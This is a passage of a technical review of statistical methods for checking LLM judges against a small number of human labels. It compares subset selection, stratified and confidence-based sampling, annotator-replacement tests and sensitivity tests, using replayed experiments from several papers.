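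How often this happens is uncertain because the toxicity data contained only forced-choice ratings. The researchers had to assume what share of people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an earlier analysis of five judges, selecting by forced-choice ratings identified the best judge as long as that share was 20% or less. At 40%, the selected judge made the right filtering decision on 42% of comments, while another judge was right on all of them. An auditor can measure this share directly by asking raters for response sets on a small sample.

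Clear options on the rating form also reduce the number of labels needed. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item on a form that covered every case worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item on a form that didn't. Going from one rating to three helped more than changing the measure of agreement.

This affects what an auditor should do with items on which Lail's model predicts a lot of disagreement and little to learn. The model ranks them last because another label wouldn't make people agree, but a better criterion might. If staff split over the curt reply because the instructions don't cover tone, adding one sentence about it could settle how to judge that reply and every other one like it.

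## Tests of how few labels can measure a judge's agreement with people

Researchers can test a labelling method by replaying an audit on data that people have already labelled in full. They hide the human labels, let the method choose a few items, reveal only those items' labels, and compare the resulting estimate of the judge's agreement with people to the figure from the full set. Because the labels already exist, they can repeat the audit hundreds of times and measure the estimates' typical error, which a real auditor can't do with one estimate and no true figure to compare it to.

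Lail's ChaosNLI experiment was a replay that estimated the split of opinion on each item. The replays below estimate a single number, the judge's overall agreement with people. Those in the next section estimate the scores of the systems being graded. A replay treats the existing labels as the truth, even where they are wrong.

### Metric Match: choosing a typical subset

With 10 or 20 labels, the estimated correlation between judge and human depends heavily on which items the auditor happens to draw. If the draw contains only middling replies, there are few real differences in quality for two raters to agree about, and the correlation comes out too low. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to spot such unlucky draws before anyone labels them:

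1. The judge and several other models score every item in the pool.
2. The auditor calculates the judge's agreement with each of the other models over the whole pool and averages the results.
3. The auditor draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the label budget.
4. The auditor calculates the same between-model average within each subset.
5. People label the subset whose average is closest to the pool's.
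6. The judge's agreement with people on that subset is the estimate.

If the between-model correlation is 0.80 over the pool and 0.55, 0.78 and 0.91 in three of the subsets, the second subset is the best candidate of the three because its correlation is closest to the pool's.

Unell and colleagues replayed this on 15 sets of human ratings of summaries, stories and medical texts, with 300 items in each. They used each of five models as the judge on every set, which made 75 settings, and ran 40 trials per setting at every budget from 5 to 50 labels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the variation between items with the variation between raters. On average, Metric Match had 18.7% less error than random subsets and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same error. In one medical example,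 25 labels worked as well as 50, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

The paper's main result, a win rate of 0.838 over random subsets, is easy to misread. It means that the average error over 40 trials was lower with Metric Match in 83.8% of comparisons. But an auditor runs only one audit, and in single trials Metric Match came closer to the truth than a random subset only 53.8% of the time. Both figures fall as the budget grows:

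| Labels | Lower average error over 40 trials | Lower error in a single trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 54% |
| 50 | 73% | 50% |

Unell and colleagues prove that the single-trial rate depends on where the chosen subset ranks among the candidates when they are ordered by their true error:

chance of beating a random subset = 1 − average rank / (number of candidates + 1)

With 20 candidates, choosing at random gives an average rank of 10.5 and a 50% chance. A 53.8% chance corresponds to an average rank of 9.7, so the chosen subset is usually only slightly better than a typical one. Average error falls by more, which suggests that the method helps mainly by avoiding the worst subsets.

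The gain also depends on the measure. Error fell by 26.7% for the ICC, 21.0% for Spearman's correlation and 17.9% for Kendall's, all of which, in the versions used here, ignore uniform harshness or leniency. It fell by only 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises uniform harshness or leniency. The label counts also understate the rating work involved, because each "label" was the average of all the available ratings for an item. Eight people rated each news summary, so 20 labels required 160 ratings.

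### When models share mistakes

Metric Match assumes that a subset that is typical for agreement between models is also typical for their agreement with people, even if the models agree with people less than with each other. Unell and colleagues say their method did worse than random selection in some settings because this assumption failed.

Metric Match's assumption can fail when models share mistakes, which is common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a version of the JEV judge made on medical conversations. Three LLM judges repeated 55.8% of those wrong verdicts, against a baseline of 27.5%. Suppose a pool of 300 items contains 30 on which every model makes the same mistake. The models agree with each other on all 30, so their agreement doesn't reveal how many are in a subset. About 11% of random subsets of 20 items contain none of them, which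 would make the judge look about 10 percentage points more accurate than it is. Another 13% contain at least four, when a proportional share would be two. Metric Match can't distinguish these subsets from representative ones, and the auditor can't test the assumption without the missing human labels.

The method also produces no confidence interval. Unell and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for lower total error, arguing that an unbiased estimate from very few labels can vary too much to be useful. That trade is reasonable if the auditor only wants a best guess, but less so if a decision depends on the result. Suppose the auditor requires a correlation of at least 0.7, and 20 labels give 0.74. If the 20 items were a random sample, a standard 95% interval would run from 0.44 to 0.89, and the auditor would know that the true correlation could well be below 0.7. With Metric Match the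 uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, but the auditor has no measure of it.

Unell and colleagues tested decisions to accept or reject a judge, using thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They counted a win when Metric Match led to the correct decision and a random subset led to the wrong one. The win rate was 0.652 averaged over trials and 0.570 in single trials. These rates presumably leave out cases where both methods reached the same decision, because otherwise random selection would have been wrong more than half the time. The win rate also doesn't measure how often either method was right, which matters more to someone about to deploy a judge.

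The thresholds need careful interpretation because the version of the ICC used in these tests measures the reliability of the human and judge scores averaged together. A value of 0.7 on that version corresponds to only 0.54 for a single rater's scores.

### Labelling until the interval is narrow enough

Stratified sampling can save labels and still give an interval. Metric Match beat a stratified method in Unell and colleagues' replay, but that method drew equally from every judge score and didn't weight the results by how common each score was. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, replayed a weighted version on three public collections of documents that people had graded for relevance to search queries. Their procedure reveals one human label at a time, recalculates the estimate and its 95% interval, and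 stops when the margin of error is no more than 0.05.

They first looked for the best way to group the items. The three judges were open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. For all three, the verdict predicted errors better than its token probability did. Each judge was much less reliable on some verdicts than on others. Using the verdict and the probability together predicted errors slightly better than using the verdict alone.

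The saving comes from weighting each group's average by the group's known size, as in the 1,000-verdict example, not from how items are chosen. The procedure picks a group with probability equal to its share of the pool, then picks an item at random within the group, so every item has the same chance of selection as in a simple random sample. An auditor who already has a random sample can therefore apply the same weights afterwards.

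The table shows four of the nine combinations of judge and collection, with one group per verdict. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the person's.

| Judge and collection | Labels to measure mean absolute error: random / stratified | Labels to measure kappa: random / stratified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Robust 2004 | 1,045 / 246 | 956 / 1,282 |
| Qwen 30B, Robust 2004 | 824 / 257 | 950 / 1,512 |
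| Mistral 7B, Deep Learning 2019 | 1,016 / 794 | 368 / 362 |
| Llama 8B, Deep Learning 2020 | 1,534 / 748 | 429 / 363 |

For mean absolute error, stratifying by verdict saved 22% to 76% of the labels across the nine combinations, generally saving the most where the verdict best predicted errors. Stratifying by probability as well as verdict raised the largest saving to 86% but made the savings less stable.

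For kappa, stratifying saved at most about 20% of labels and sometimes made things worse. On Robust 2004, over 85% of the pairs fell into the "not relevant" group, and the kappa formula requires a good number of labels from every group. Qwen's true kappa there was 0.211, but the stratified estimates averaged 0.130 after 1,512 labels. This error of 0.08 exceeded the 0.05 margin at which the procedure was supposed to stop. A design tested on average error may therefore not work for an auditor who plans to report kappa.

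A different approach is to calculate a sufficient number of labels in advance. Four of the Metric Match researchers did this for the ICC in an abstract by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, using a Chernoff bound, a type of inequality that limits how often a sample can stray far from the truth. A related inequality for simple agreement rates shows how cautious such bounds can be. To be within 10 points with 95% probability, whatever the true rate, it requires

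ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.10²) ≈ 185 labels

If the true rate is 85%, the usual approximation gives about 49 labels. The abstract also proposes seven ways of selecting items and reports up to 41% better precision for the ICC than random sampling, but an auditor can't plan on getting the best case.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

An auditor who has measured agreement still has to decide how much is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* sets the standard by the people who would otherwise do the work:

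1. At least three people label a random sample of items, and so does the judge.
2. The auditor sets one person aside and compares that person's labels, and the judge's, with those of the remaining people. For pass/fail labels, the score on each item is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
3. The auditor counts the items on which the judge scored at least as well as the person, and those on which the person scored at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
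4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share of items is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the judge's lower cost.
5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that, compared with one annotator, the judge matches the other annotators better on 10 of 100 items, worse on 12 and equally well on 78. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 88% and the annotator's is 90%, and the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points. With a margin of 20 points, the judge wins easily. With a margin of 10 points, the p-value is 0.046, which is too high once the auditor corrects for testing three annotators. With the same rates on 200 items, the p-value would be below 0.01 and the judge would win.

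The number of labels needed therefore depends on how much worse than a person the judge is allowed to be. In the paper's experiments, the best model for each dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items at a margin of 20 points, and in half the datasets with fewer than 50. At 10 points, it typically needed 100 to 150 items. The paper recommends a margin of 20 points when the annotators are experts and 10 when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more. This makes the test easier to pass in the fields where mistakes may be most serious. Each item needs labels from at least three people, so 100 items require at least 300 labels.

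The test covered ten datasets and six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed, but results varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An auditor who uses a judge for several criteria should test it on each one.

Setting a person aside gives the judge and that person the same target. Work by He and colleagues describes how less careful comparisons can go wrong. If an auditor picks out the items on which people disagreed, the people's measured agreement on those items is low partly because of that selection, which did not depend on the judge's scores. Even a human rater put in the judge's place can then appear to do better than the panel.

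One practical obstacle is that the same people have to label all the items. This ruled out 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used for AltRA-Test, which needs only three or more labels per item, from anyone. In their simulations, where they knew whether the judge was more accurate than the people, its error rates were:

| Items, with at least three labels each | Better judges wrongly rejected | Worse judges wrongly accepted |
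|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | Under 5% |
| 150 | 6% | Under 5% |
| 200 | 2% | Under 5% |

These rates barely changed when each simulated annotator labelled only one item. A set of photographs with known correct labels gave some confirmation on real data. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

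On other real datasets, the judges that passed with 300 items could typically have passed with about 111. This figure excludes the judges that failed at 300, some of which might have passed with more items. The test also becomes meaningless when people barely agree, because its margin grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2.

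### Cheaper rules for rejecting a judge

Some judges are poor enough to reject with less work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends dropping a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is below 0.2. The judge in the 100-item table is just under this limit, at 0.19. The guide also does not report judge-corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, but 15 is far too few to apply the correlation rule. If 15 labels gave a squared correlation of 0.36, the 95% interval for that value would run from about 0.02 to 0.72.

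In some fields even a modest sample of human labels is hard to get. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for old programming languages such as COBOL, which few experts still know. It presents SparseAlign, a framework for validating judges with very few labels, and warns of a circular process in which a company uses an unchecked judge to approve its models' output.

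### Choosing between candidate judges

Comparing judges is often harder than showing that one is acceptable, because good candidates tend to perform similarly. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used 50 labelled responses to compare eight ways of judging whether a medical chatbot expressed appropriate uncertainty. The intervals for kappa overlapped so much that the study didn't rank them. All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the human raters' own approval rates ranged from 52% to 70%, so how lenient a judge looks depends on who labels the sample.

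For pass/fail verdicts, an auditor can make a small budget go further by labelling only the items on which two judges differ. Where they give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so a label can't favour either. Suppose two judges differ on 300 of 2,000 replies. The auditor randomly selects 50 of the 300, and people side with judge A on 33 and judge B on 17. A split this uneven would happen about 3% of the time if the judges were equally good. The estimated gap in overall agreement is

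15% × (66% − 34%) = 4.8 points

A simple random sample would need about 333 labels to include 50 such replies. Labels on those 50 replies show which judge is better, but not whether either is good enough to use.

The choice of agreement measure can also change which judge ranks first. Alongside its pass/fail result, the Alternative Annotator Test gives each judge an average advantage probability, the chance that it matches the other annotators at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator does. This probability usually ranked judges much as accuracy or correlation did, but on news summaries its ranking was nearly the opposite of the ranking by correlation. Mistral 7B had the highest advantage probability, 0.62, and the lowest correlation with people, 0.12, while GPT-4o had an advantage probability of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. The paper attributes this partly to unbalanced labels,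 which favor a judge that gives the most common score.

### High agreement with little sensitivity

A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure, rather than something that happens to accompany it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test this in LLM judges by editing the text they grade. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, leave the correct verdict unchanged. Others are small but should change it. The result is two numbers:

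invariance = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. One that passes everything has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity but no invariance. Chen and colleagues always report the two numbers separately, because averaging them would give these useless judges the same score.

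The researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits mattered. Judges often differ in how readily they change a verdict, so the researchers asked for graded scores and set the cut-offs themselves to compare judges at similar levels of invariance. Where invariance was at least 0.90, it averaged 0.945, but sensitivity was only 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts.

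All seven detected some exaggerations more often than others. Sensitivity was 12 points higher for changes that widened a claim's scope than for changes that made it stronger. For example, changing "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins widens its scope, while saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance makes the claim stronger.

Ordinary agreement scores can miss this weakness because superficial features help predict the labels in many test sets. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that saw only the surface form of the answers, such as their length. On five public test sets, these predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of chatbot comparisons. In RewardBench, where the designers had tried to control for length, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7%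 of pairs. Norman and colleagues found little length bias in their 21 judges, but a judge that responds to other surface features can still score well on such a test set without recognising quality.

These figures don't show that most of a good judge's agreement is spurious. Guessing would get about half of a balanced set of pairs right, and people may sometimes have good reasons to prefer a shorter or better formatted answer. Chen and colleagues also haven't yet measured how much the inherited labels inflate a judge's accuracy, which would require new human labels for each sentence. Their sensitivity result comes from one kind of task, but the missed exaggerations resemble Tang and Qu's finding that LLMs missed most of the doubtful labels in English grammar.

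An auditor can run a small version of the test on the refund chatbot. The auditor takes 30 replies that correctly state the 30-day limit and makes two copies of each, one reworded and one changed to promise a refund after 40 days. A person confirms that the reworded copies should still pass and the changed ones should fail. If the judge marks only 10 of the 30 changed copies as failures, its sensitivity to this error is probably between 19% and 51%. Finding 30 real replies with the same mistake by random sampling might take hundreds of labels.

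## Tests of whether uncertainty-directed labelling beats simple sampling

In the 1,000-verdict example, shifting labels from confident to unsure verdicts lowered the standard error from 2.93 to 2.72 points. That calculation used the true agreement rates of both groups, which a real auditor doesn't know. The auditor must either trust the judge's confidence, which may be wrong, or use some labels to find out where the judge errs. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much of the gain remains without those rates, in replays on data that people had already labelled.

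Their replays estimate the human score of the systems under evaluation, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people would pass, rather than the judge's agreement with people. For pass/fail verdicts, the two problems are nearly the same. The agreement rate equals the human pass rate among replies the judge passed, and 100% minus the human pass rate among replies it failed. In either set, an estimate that is two points off for one rate is two points off for the other. As long as no group of items mixes the judge's passes with its fails, any label quotas fixed in advance give the same expected squared error for both problems. The gain from dividing items into groups doesn't carry over, because it depends on how much the groups differ in the quantity being estimated.

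### The data and the reference method

Three of the datasets contain human preferences between two responses to the same request: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two open models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, judged each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues used the Chatbot Arena data for two separate questions, making eight preference comparisons in all. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains 19 question-answering systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions. Five people decided by majority whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic checker called AutoAIS scored every answer. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues revealed human labels for a quarter of each pool, or 250 per AttributedQA system.

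Every method had to beat a simple one that uses the scores only to organise the sample:

1. The auditor sorts the items by score and cuts the list into ten bins of equal size.
2. People label the same fraction of each bin, chosen at random.
3. The auditor averages the human labels within each bin and weights the bins by size.

When a dataset has natural groups, such as HelpSteer3's four kinds of task, each group gets its own ten bins. The method needs no fitted model or second round of labelling, and it is hard to beat. Without the score bins, squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference comparisons and up to three times as high on AttributedQA. The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores rather than the binning itself.

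### Correction after stratification

An auditor who has already sampled by score might still hope to gain from prediction-powered inference. The 100-item audit shows why the gain may be small. The tuned estimate of the pass rate there was 82.7%. Weighting the sample by verdict gives the same figure. The judge passed 93% of the pool, and people passed 86.7% of such replies in the sample. It failed the other 7%, and people passed 30% of those:

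0.93 × 86.7% + 0.07 × 30% = 82.7%

With plain pass/fail verdicts the two methods are the same calculation, so doing both adds nothing.

Scores contain more detail than verdicts, so a correction could still pick up differences within a bin. Liu and colleagues calculated the largest gain possible from any fixed linear correction by using all the human labels to choose its coefficients. This lowered squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. For an AttributedQA system with 250 labels, the top of that range is equivalent to about 10 extra labels. A correction that learned its coefficients from only the sampled labels did slightly worse than no correction on all eight preference comparisons, and at most 2.5% better on AttributedQA.

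Recalibrating the scores helps much more when the sample is drawn without using them. On the preference comparisons, three recalibration methods lowered squared error by 4% to 38% with no score bins, but made almost no difference with ten. An auditor who already has a plain random sample should therefore recalibrate the scores, while one who is still planning the sample can get most of the benefit by using score bins.

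Using more bins can increase the error. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, splitting each of the four task types into ten bins made 40 groups, 30 of which got only two labels, and the error was slightly higher than with five bins per type. Fitting a separate correction in every bin is even worse when there are few labels. With 5% of the preference items labelled, it raised squared error to between 1.3 and 2.1 times that of the uncorrected average.

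### Quotas set by the judge's confidence

Unequal quotas can bring larger gains because Neyman's rule assigns more labels to bins where human labels vary more. The auditor has to predict that variation before seeing any labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) proposed predicting it from the judge's probabilities. In the AttributedQA version, a bin with an average score of m has a predicted standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). That is 0.5 for a bin averaging 0.5 and about 0.1 for one averaging 0.99, so the second bin gets about a fifth as many labels.

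Fisch and colleagues had good results with such quotas. On a set of summaries, 300 labels combined with stratification, correction and confidence-based quotas gave an interval about as narrow as 600 human labels alone. On a task of classifying galaxies, the quotas by themselves accounted for ten percentage points of the reduction in interval width. The gains from quotas were smaller on the summaries and on AttributedQA, where the paper tested one system. Liu and colleagues tested all 19, and the results differed enormously:

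| Addition to proportional sampling in ten bins | Squared error, 8 preference comparisons | Squared error, 19 AttributedQA systems |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible linear correction | −1.0% to −3.5% | −1.5% to −5.3% |
| Correction learned from the sample | +0.1% to +0.5% | −2.5% to +0.4% |
| Best possible quotas | −1.0% to −11.1% | −7.8% to −69.3% |
| Quotas from the judge's confidence | −7.1% to +3.9% | −49.5% to +71.7% |

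Confidence-based quotas lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems. One checker scored all 19 on the same questions, so these results are weaker evidence than 19 independent tests. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, even perfect quotas would have gained at most 3.3%, which means human labels varied about as much in one bin as in another.

The best result came from a system where the checker's low scores were reliable. In each of the five lowest bins, every answer had the same human label, so one label per bin would have given the bin's average. Moving labels from those bins to others halved the squared error.

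The worst result came from a system whose top bin held 100 answers with scores close to 1. The formula predicted almost no variation there and cut the quota from 25 labels to 5. In fact, people accepted only 77% of those answers. A bin adds to the variance of the final estimate by

(bin's share of the pool)² × variance of its human labels × (1 / labels − 1 / bin size)

Going from 25 labels to 5 raises the last factor from 0.03 to 0.19, so this bin's contribution grew more than sixfold. Moving those 20 labels to other bins could not reduce their contributions by nearly as much. The same problem would arise in an audit if the judge were almost certain about a tenth of its verdicts but wrong on 23% of those. The auditor would need labels on those verdicts, but the rule would assign them elsewhere.

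Overconfidence made quotas worse in 26 of 27 comparisons. Squared error rose when Liu and colleagues sharpened the judges' probabilities, so that 80% became 94%, and changed nothing else. Softening the probabilities, so that 80% became 67%, lowered the error in 20 comparisons. Better calibration doesn't fully explain the improvement, since in one comparison the error fell even though the softened scores matched human labels less well. Softening also moved the quotas closer to proportional ones in 25 comparisons, which probably explains much of the improvement.

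An auditor can build in that caution by adding a constant to every predicted standard deviation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* adds 0.75, which would have given the neglected bin at least 15 labels. In that paper's tests, the method cut squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, and needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision. Those tests used exam questions with known answers, so they don't show how well the rule works when people disagree.

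A small labelling budget limits how much uncertainty-directed labelling can help or hurt. With 50 labels per AttributedQA system, a proportional quota is five labels per bin, and Liu and colleagues required at least two. Setting quotas by confidence lowered squared error for 14 systems, and the change ranged from a 29% reduction to a 28% increase. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the gain was 7.1% with a quarter of the items labelled, but only 2.6% with a twentieth labelled.

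### Paying for a pilot

An auditor can label a small pilot sample, see where human labels differ from the judge's scores, and use those differences, rather than the judge's confidence, to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the pilot used about a fifth of the budget, or 50 of the 250 labels for each AttributedQA system.

Including the pilot labels in the final estimate can bias it. Suppose that people would pass 80% of the replies in a large bin, and the auditor labels five of them as a pilot. If all five pass, the bin looks uniform and gets only 5 more labels. Otherwise it gets 20 more. All five pass about 33% of the time, and the expected pass rate over all 10 labels is then 90%. In the other cases, the pilot pass rate averages 70%, and the 20 later labels bring the expected rate over all 25 up to 78%. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages 82%,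 two points too high, because the pilot makes up half of the labels when all five pass but only a fifth otherwise.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of using the pilot labels:

- Pooling averages all the labels in a bin. It has the bias just described, which reached 1.83 points on AttributedQA.
- Completion counts each pilot label only for the item it belongs to and estimates the rest of the bin from the later labels. It is unbiased but wasteful, with about 19% more squared error even when the quotas are proportional.
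- A composite method mixes the pilot average with the completion estimate, using weights fixed before the pilot. This is also unbiased, and it wastes less.

With quotas learned from the pilot, pooling beat the proportional reference for 14 of the 19 systems, even though pooling is biased. The composite method beat the reference for one system, and completion beat it for none.

However, the auditor did better by ignoring the pilot's results and using the judge's confidence to set the quotas for the remaining 200 labels. Pooling then had a lower error than with learned quotas for all 19 systems, and beat the proportional reference for 17. Using confidence to set every quota beat the reference for only 13. The worst case also fell from 72% more squared error to 25%. Since the pilot's results did not affect these quotas, the improvement came from spreading the first 50 labels proportionally,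 which stopped any bin from losing nearly all its labels. An auditor can do this in a single round, without bias, by allocating 50 labels proportionally across the bins and the other 200 according to confidence.

Learned quotas did become competitive when Liu and colleagues moderated them. The table compares four ways of setting the later quotas, all with pooling. Its last column shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value across the 19 systems.

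| Quotas after the pilot | Lower error than confidence-based quotas | Median squared error, relative to confidence-based quotas | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the judge's confidence | – | 1.00 | 93.75% to 95.08% |
| Learned from the pilot | 0 of 19 | 1.10 | 75.24% to 91.22% |
| Halfway between learned and proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.02 | 92.17% to 94.02% |
| Halfway between learned and confidence-based | 17 of 19 | 0.93 | 88.09% to 93.54% |

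The last row is the study's best evidence that the benefit of a pilot can outweigh the labels it uses. The typical gain was 7%, and it didn't extend to the preference data, where the same mixture helped in only one of eight comparisons. The intervals were also too narrow, so an auditor who used this method to show that a judge agrees with people at least 85% of the time would claim success too often.

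Confidence intervals can still be too narrow after the bias is removed. With the composite method and learned quotas, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only 85% to 93% of the time. The variance estimate was right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, because a few very large estimates made up for many small ones. When Liu and colleagues substituted the true variance, coverage rose to 94% or more. Coverage can also be too low with fixed quotas when bins have very few labels. At 100 labels, confidence-based quotas gave 86% coverage for the system with the neglected top bin. If a bin has only two labels and they agree, its estimated variance is zero. Merging bins is one remedy, but the auditor has to check the coverage again afterwards.

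### Choosing items one at a time

Active statistical inference (ASI) selects each item with a probability that depends on the judge's uncertainty. RobustASI, the method from *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, uses a pilot to set how far these probabilities move towards uniform sampling.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, directing labels towards uncertain items helped, but usually by less than sampling proportionally from score bins. They first compared RobustASI with a control that used the same pilot and estimator but selected the remaining items uniformly. RobustASI had a lower squared error for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. When compared with proportional sampling from ten score bins, it had a lower squared error for only 4 systems, while a version of ASI with a hard limit on labels did for 7. On the preference data, RobustASI never beat the score bins.

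RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels. It exceeded its budget of 250 in about 48% of runs, though usually not by much, since the average was barely above 250. Adjusting for the number of labels each method actually used did not change the counts of 4 and 7.

The papers that introduced these methods mostly compared them with uniform sampling that used the same predictions, and in that comparison the methods needed fewer labels. Zrnic and Candès needed about 25% fewer in a survey of political opinion, 20% to 25% fewer in a study of proteins, and over 60% fewer in an analysis of age and income in census data. The census analysis estimated a regression slope, which depends much more on some people's incomes than on others', so its result is a poor guide to what an auditor would save when estimating an average such as an agreement rate.

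Active sampling can do worse than uniform sampling when the predictor is bad, as it did in a test with a model trained on only 10 survey responses. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses reversed this, and active sampling then needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling. An LLM judge with a fixed prompt doesn't improve in this way during an audit, but a separate model that predicts the judge's errors could.

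*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* includes tests close to an LLM audit. GPT-4o labelled texts for political leaning, politeness and misinformation and stated its confidence, which active sampling used to choose texts for people to label. The ordinary version often produced wide intervals because GPT-4o was overconfident. The robust version was essentially never worse than uniform or ordinary active sampling, and sometimes much better than both. This fits the 18 wins out of 19 in Liu and colleagues' replay. The theoretical guarantee that the robust version does no worse than either alternative applies only to large samples, and the method remains sensitive to a setting that controls how much error it allows for in the uncertainty estimates.

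Adaptive methods can also make choices that score bins don't address, such as which judges to use for each item. The method of Brawand and colleagues does this, and can produce narrower intervals than methods limited to one judge. The gains varied with prices, budgets and the pattern of errors. The method learns where the judges err from a separate, fully labelled set that doesn't count towards its budget. An auditor with only 100 labels would have to take that set from the 100.

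*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive selection with a correction based on a model's predictions. On tabular data and image classification, the method estimated error rates more accurately than existing methods, and its intervals reached their target coverage with far fewer labels. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler, related method within score bins. With proportional quotas on AttributedQA, its squared error ranged from 5% lower to 16% higher than that of random selection in the same bins.

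### Picking the best system

Many evaluations are used to choose between systems, and a method that measures most systems more accurately can still make that choice worse. Confidence-based quotas lowered squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but with 250 labels per system they identified the best system in 97.21% of replays, compared with 99.07% for proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, confidence-based quotas picked the wrong system in 14.2% of replays, compared with 10.1% for proportional quotas.

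Much of this is due to which systems' estimates got worse. The true best system had a human score of 71.4%, about six points ahead of the next. Confidence-based quotas raised the squared error of its estimate by 51%, the second-largest increase of the 19. The estimates for the systems closest behind it improved slightly, but not enough to make up for this much noisier one. The checker's overconfidence did the most damage to the estimates for two systems that reranked the documents they retrieved, one of which happened to be the best system.

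Labelling the same questions for every system also helps when comparing them, because an unusually hard batch lowers all the estimates together and leaves the differences about right. Confidence-based quotas differ between systems, so the errors cancelled less. When labels were drawn in a common question order, these quotas misranked 6.85% of system pairs, against 6.68% for simple sampling. When each system had an independent draw, the quotas misranked slightly fewer pairs than simple sampling, 7.66% against 7.82%, but still picked the wrong winner more often.

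The mixture of learned and confidence-based quotas picked the best system in 99.40% of replays and reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs to 5.99%, although it was slightly worse than proportional quotas at identifying the top three. The case for a pilot is therefore stronger when the goal is to choose a system and nobody needs an interval. An auditor choosing between candidate judges faces a similar problem, and should test a sampling plan by how often it picks the right judge.

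### When each method is justified

Liu and colleagues recommend that an auditor with no earlier human labels use proportional sampling in five to ten score bins, or fewer if the budget is very small. With 100 labels for several thousand chatbot replies, the auditor could sort the replies by the judge's probability of "pass", divide the list into five equal bins and draw 20 replies at random from each. Because the bins are equal in size, the average of the 100 results needs no weighting. To estimate agreement as well, the auditor should move the nearest cut to the point where the judge's verdict changes from fail to pass, and weight the bins by their new sizes.

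Confidence-based quotas are worth using if earlier human labels, on similar items scored by the same judge, vary less where the judge is confident. The auditor can replay confidence-based and proportional quotas on those labels and compare the errors. Without such evidence, the auditor can limit the harm from overconfidence by dividing some of the labels among the bins in proportion to their size. On AttributedQA, dividing a fifth of the labels this way was enough to make a large difference.

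A pilot makes sense when the auditor wants the best single estimate or a ranking, can run a second round of labelling, and has seen learned quotas do best in a replay on similar data. Quotas fixed in advance are safer if the result needs a confidence interval. They are also the simplest way to stay within a strict budget, because stopping RobustASI at the limit changes the selection probabilities its estimate depends on. Active selection helps more when the auditor is choosing among several judges, wants to estimate something more complicated than an average, or can retrain a predictor of the judge's errors as labels arrive.

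None of these replays measured how many of the judge's mistakes each method found. A developer who wants examples of mistakes to fix still has good reason to start with the uncertain verdicts, even if a proportional sample gives a better estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

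## Correcting individual verdicts from a few human checks

The replays in the previous section used human labels to estimate an average. An auditor can also use these labels to correct verdicts that no person has read, without changing the judge. The auditor can keep each verdict, flip it (turn a pass into a fail, or pick the other answer), or send it to a person.

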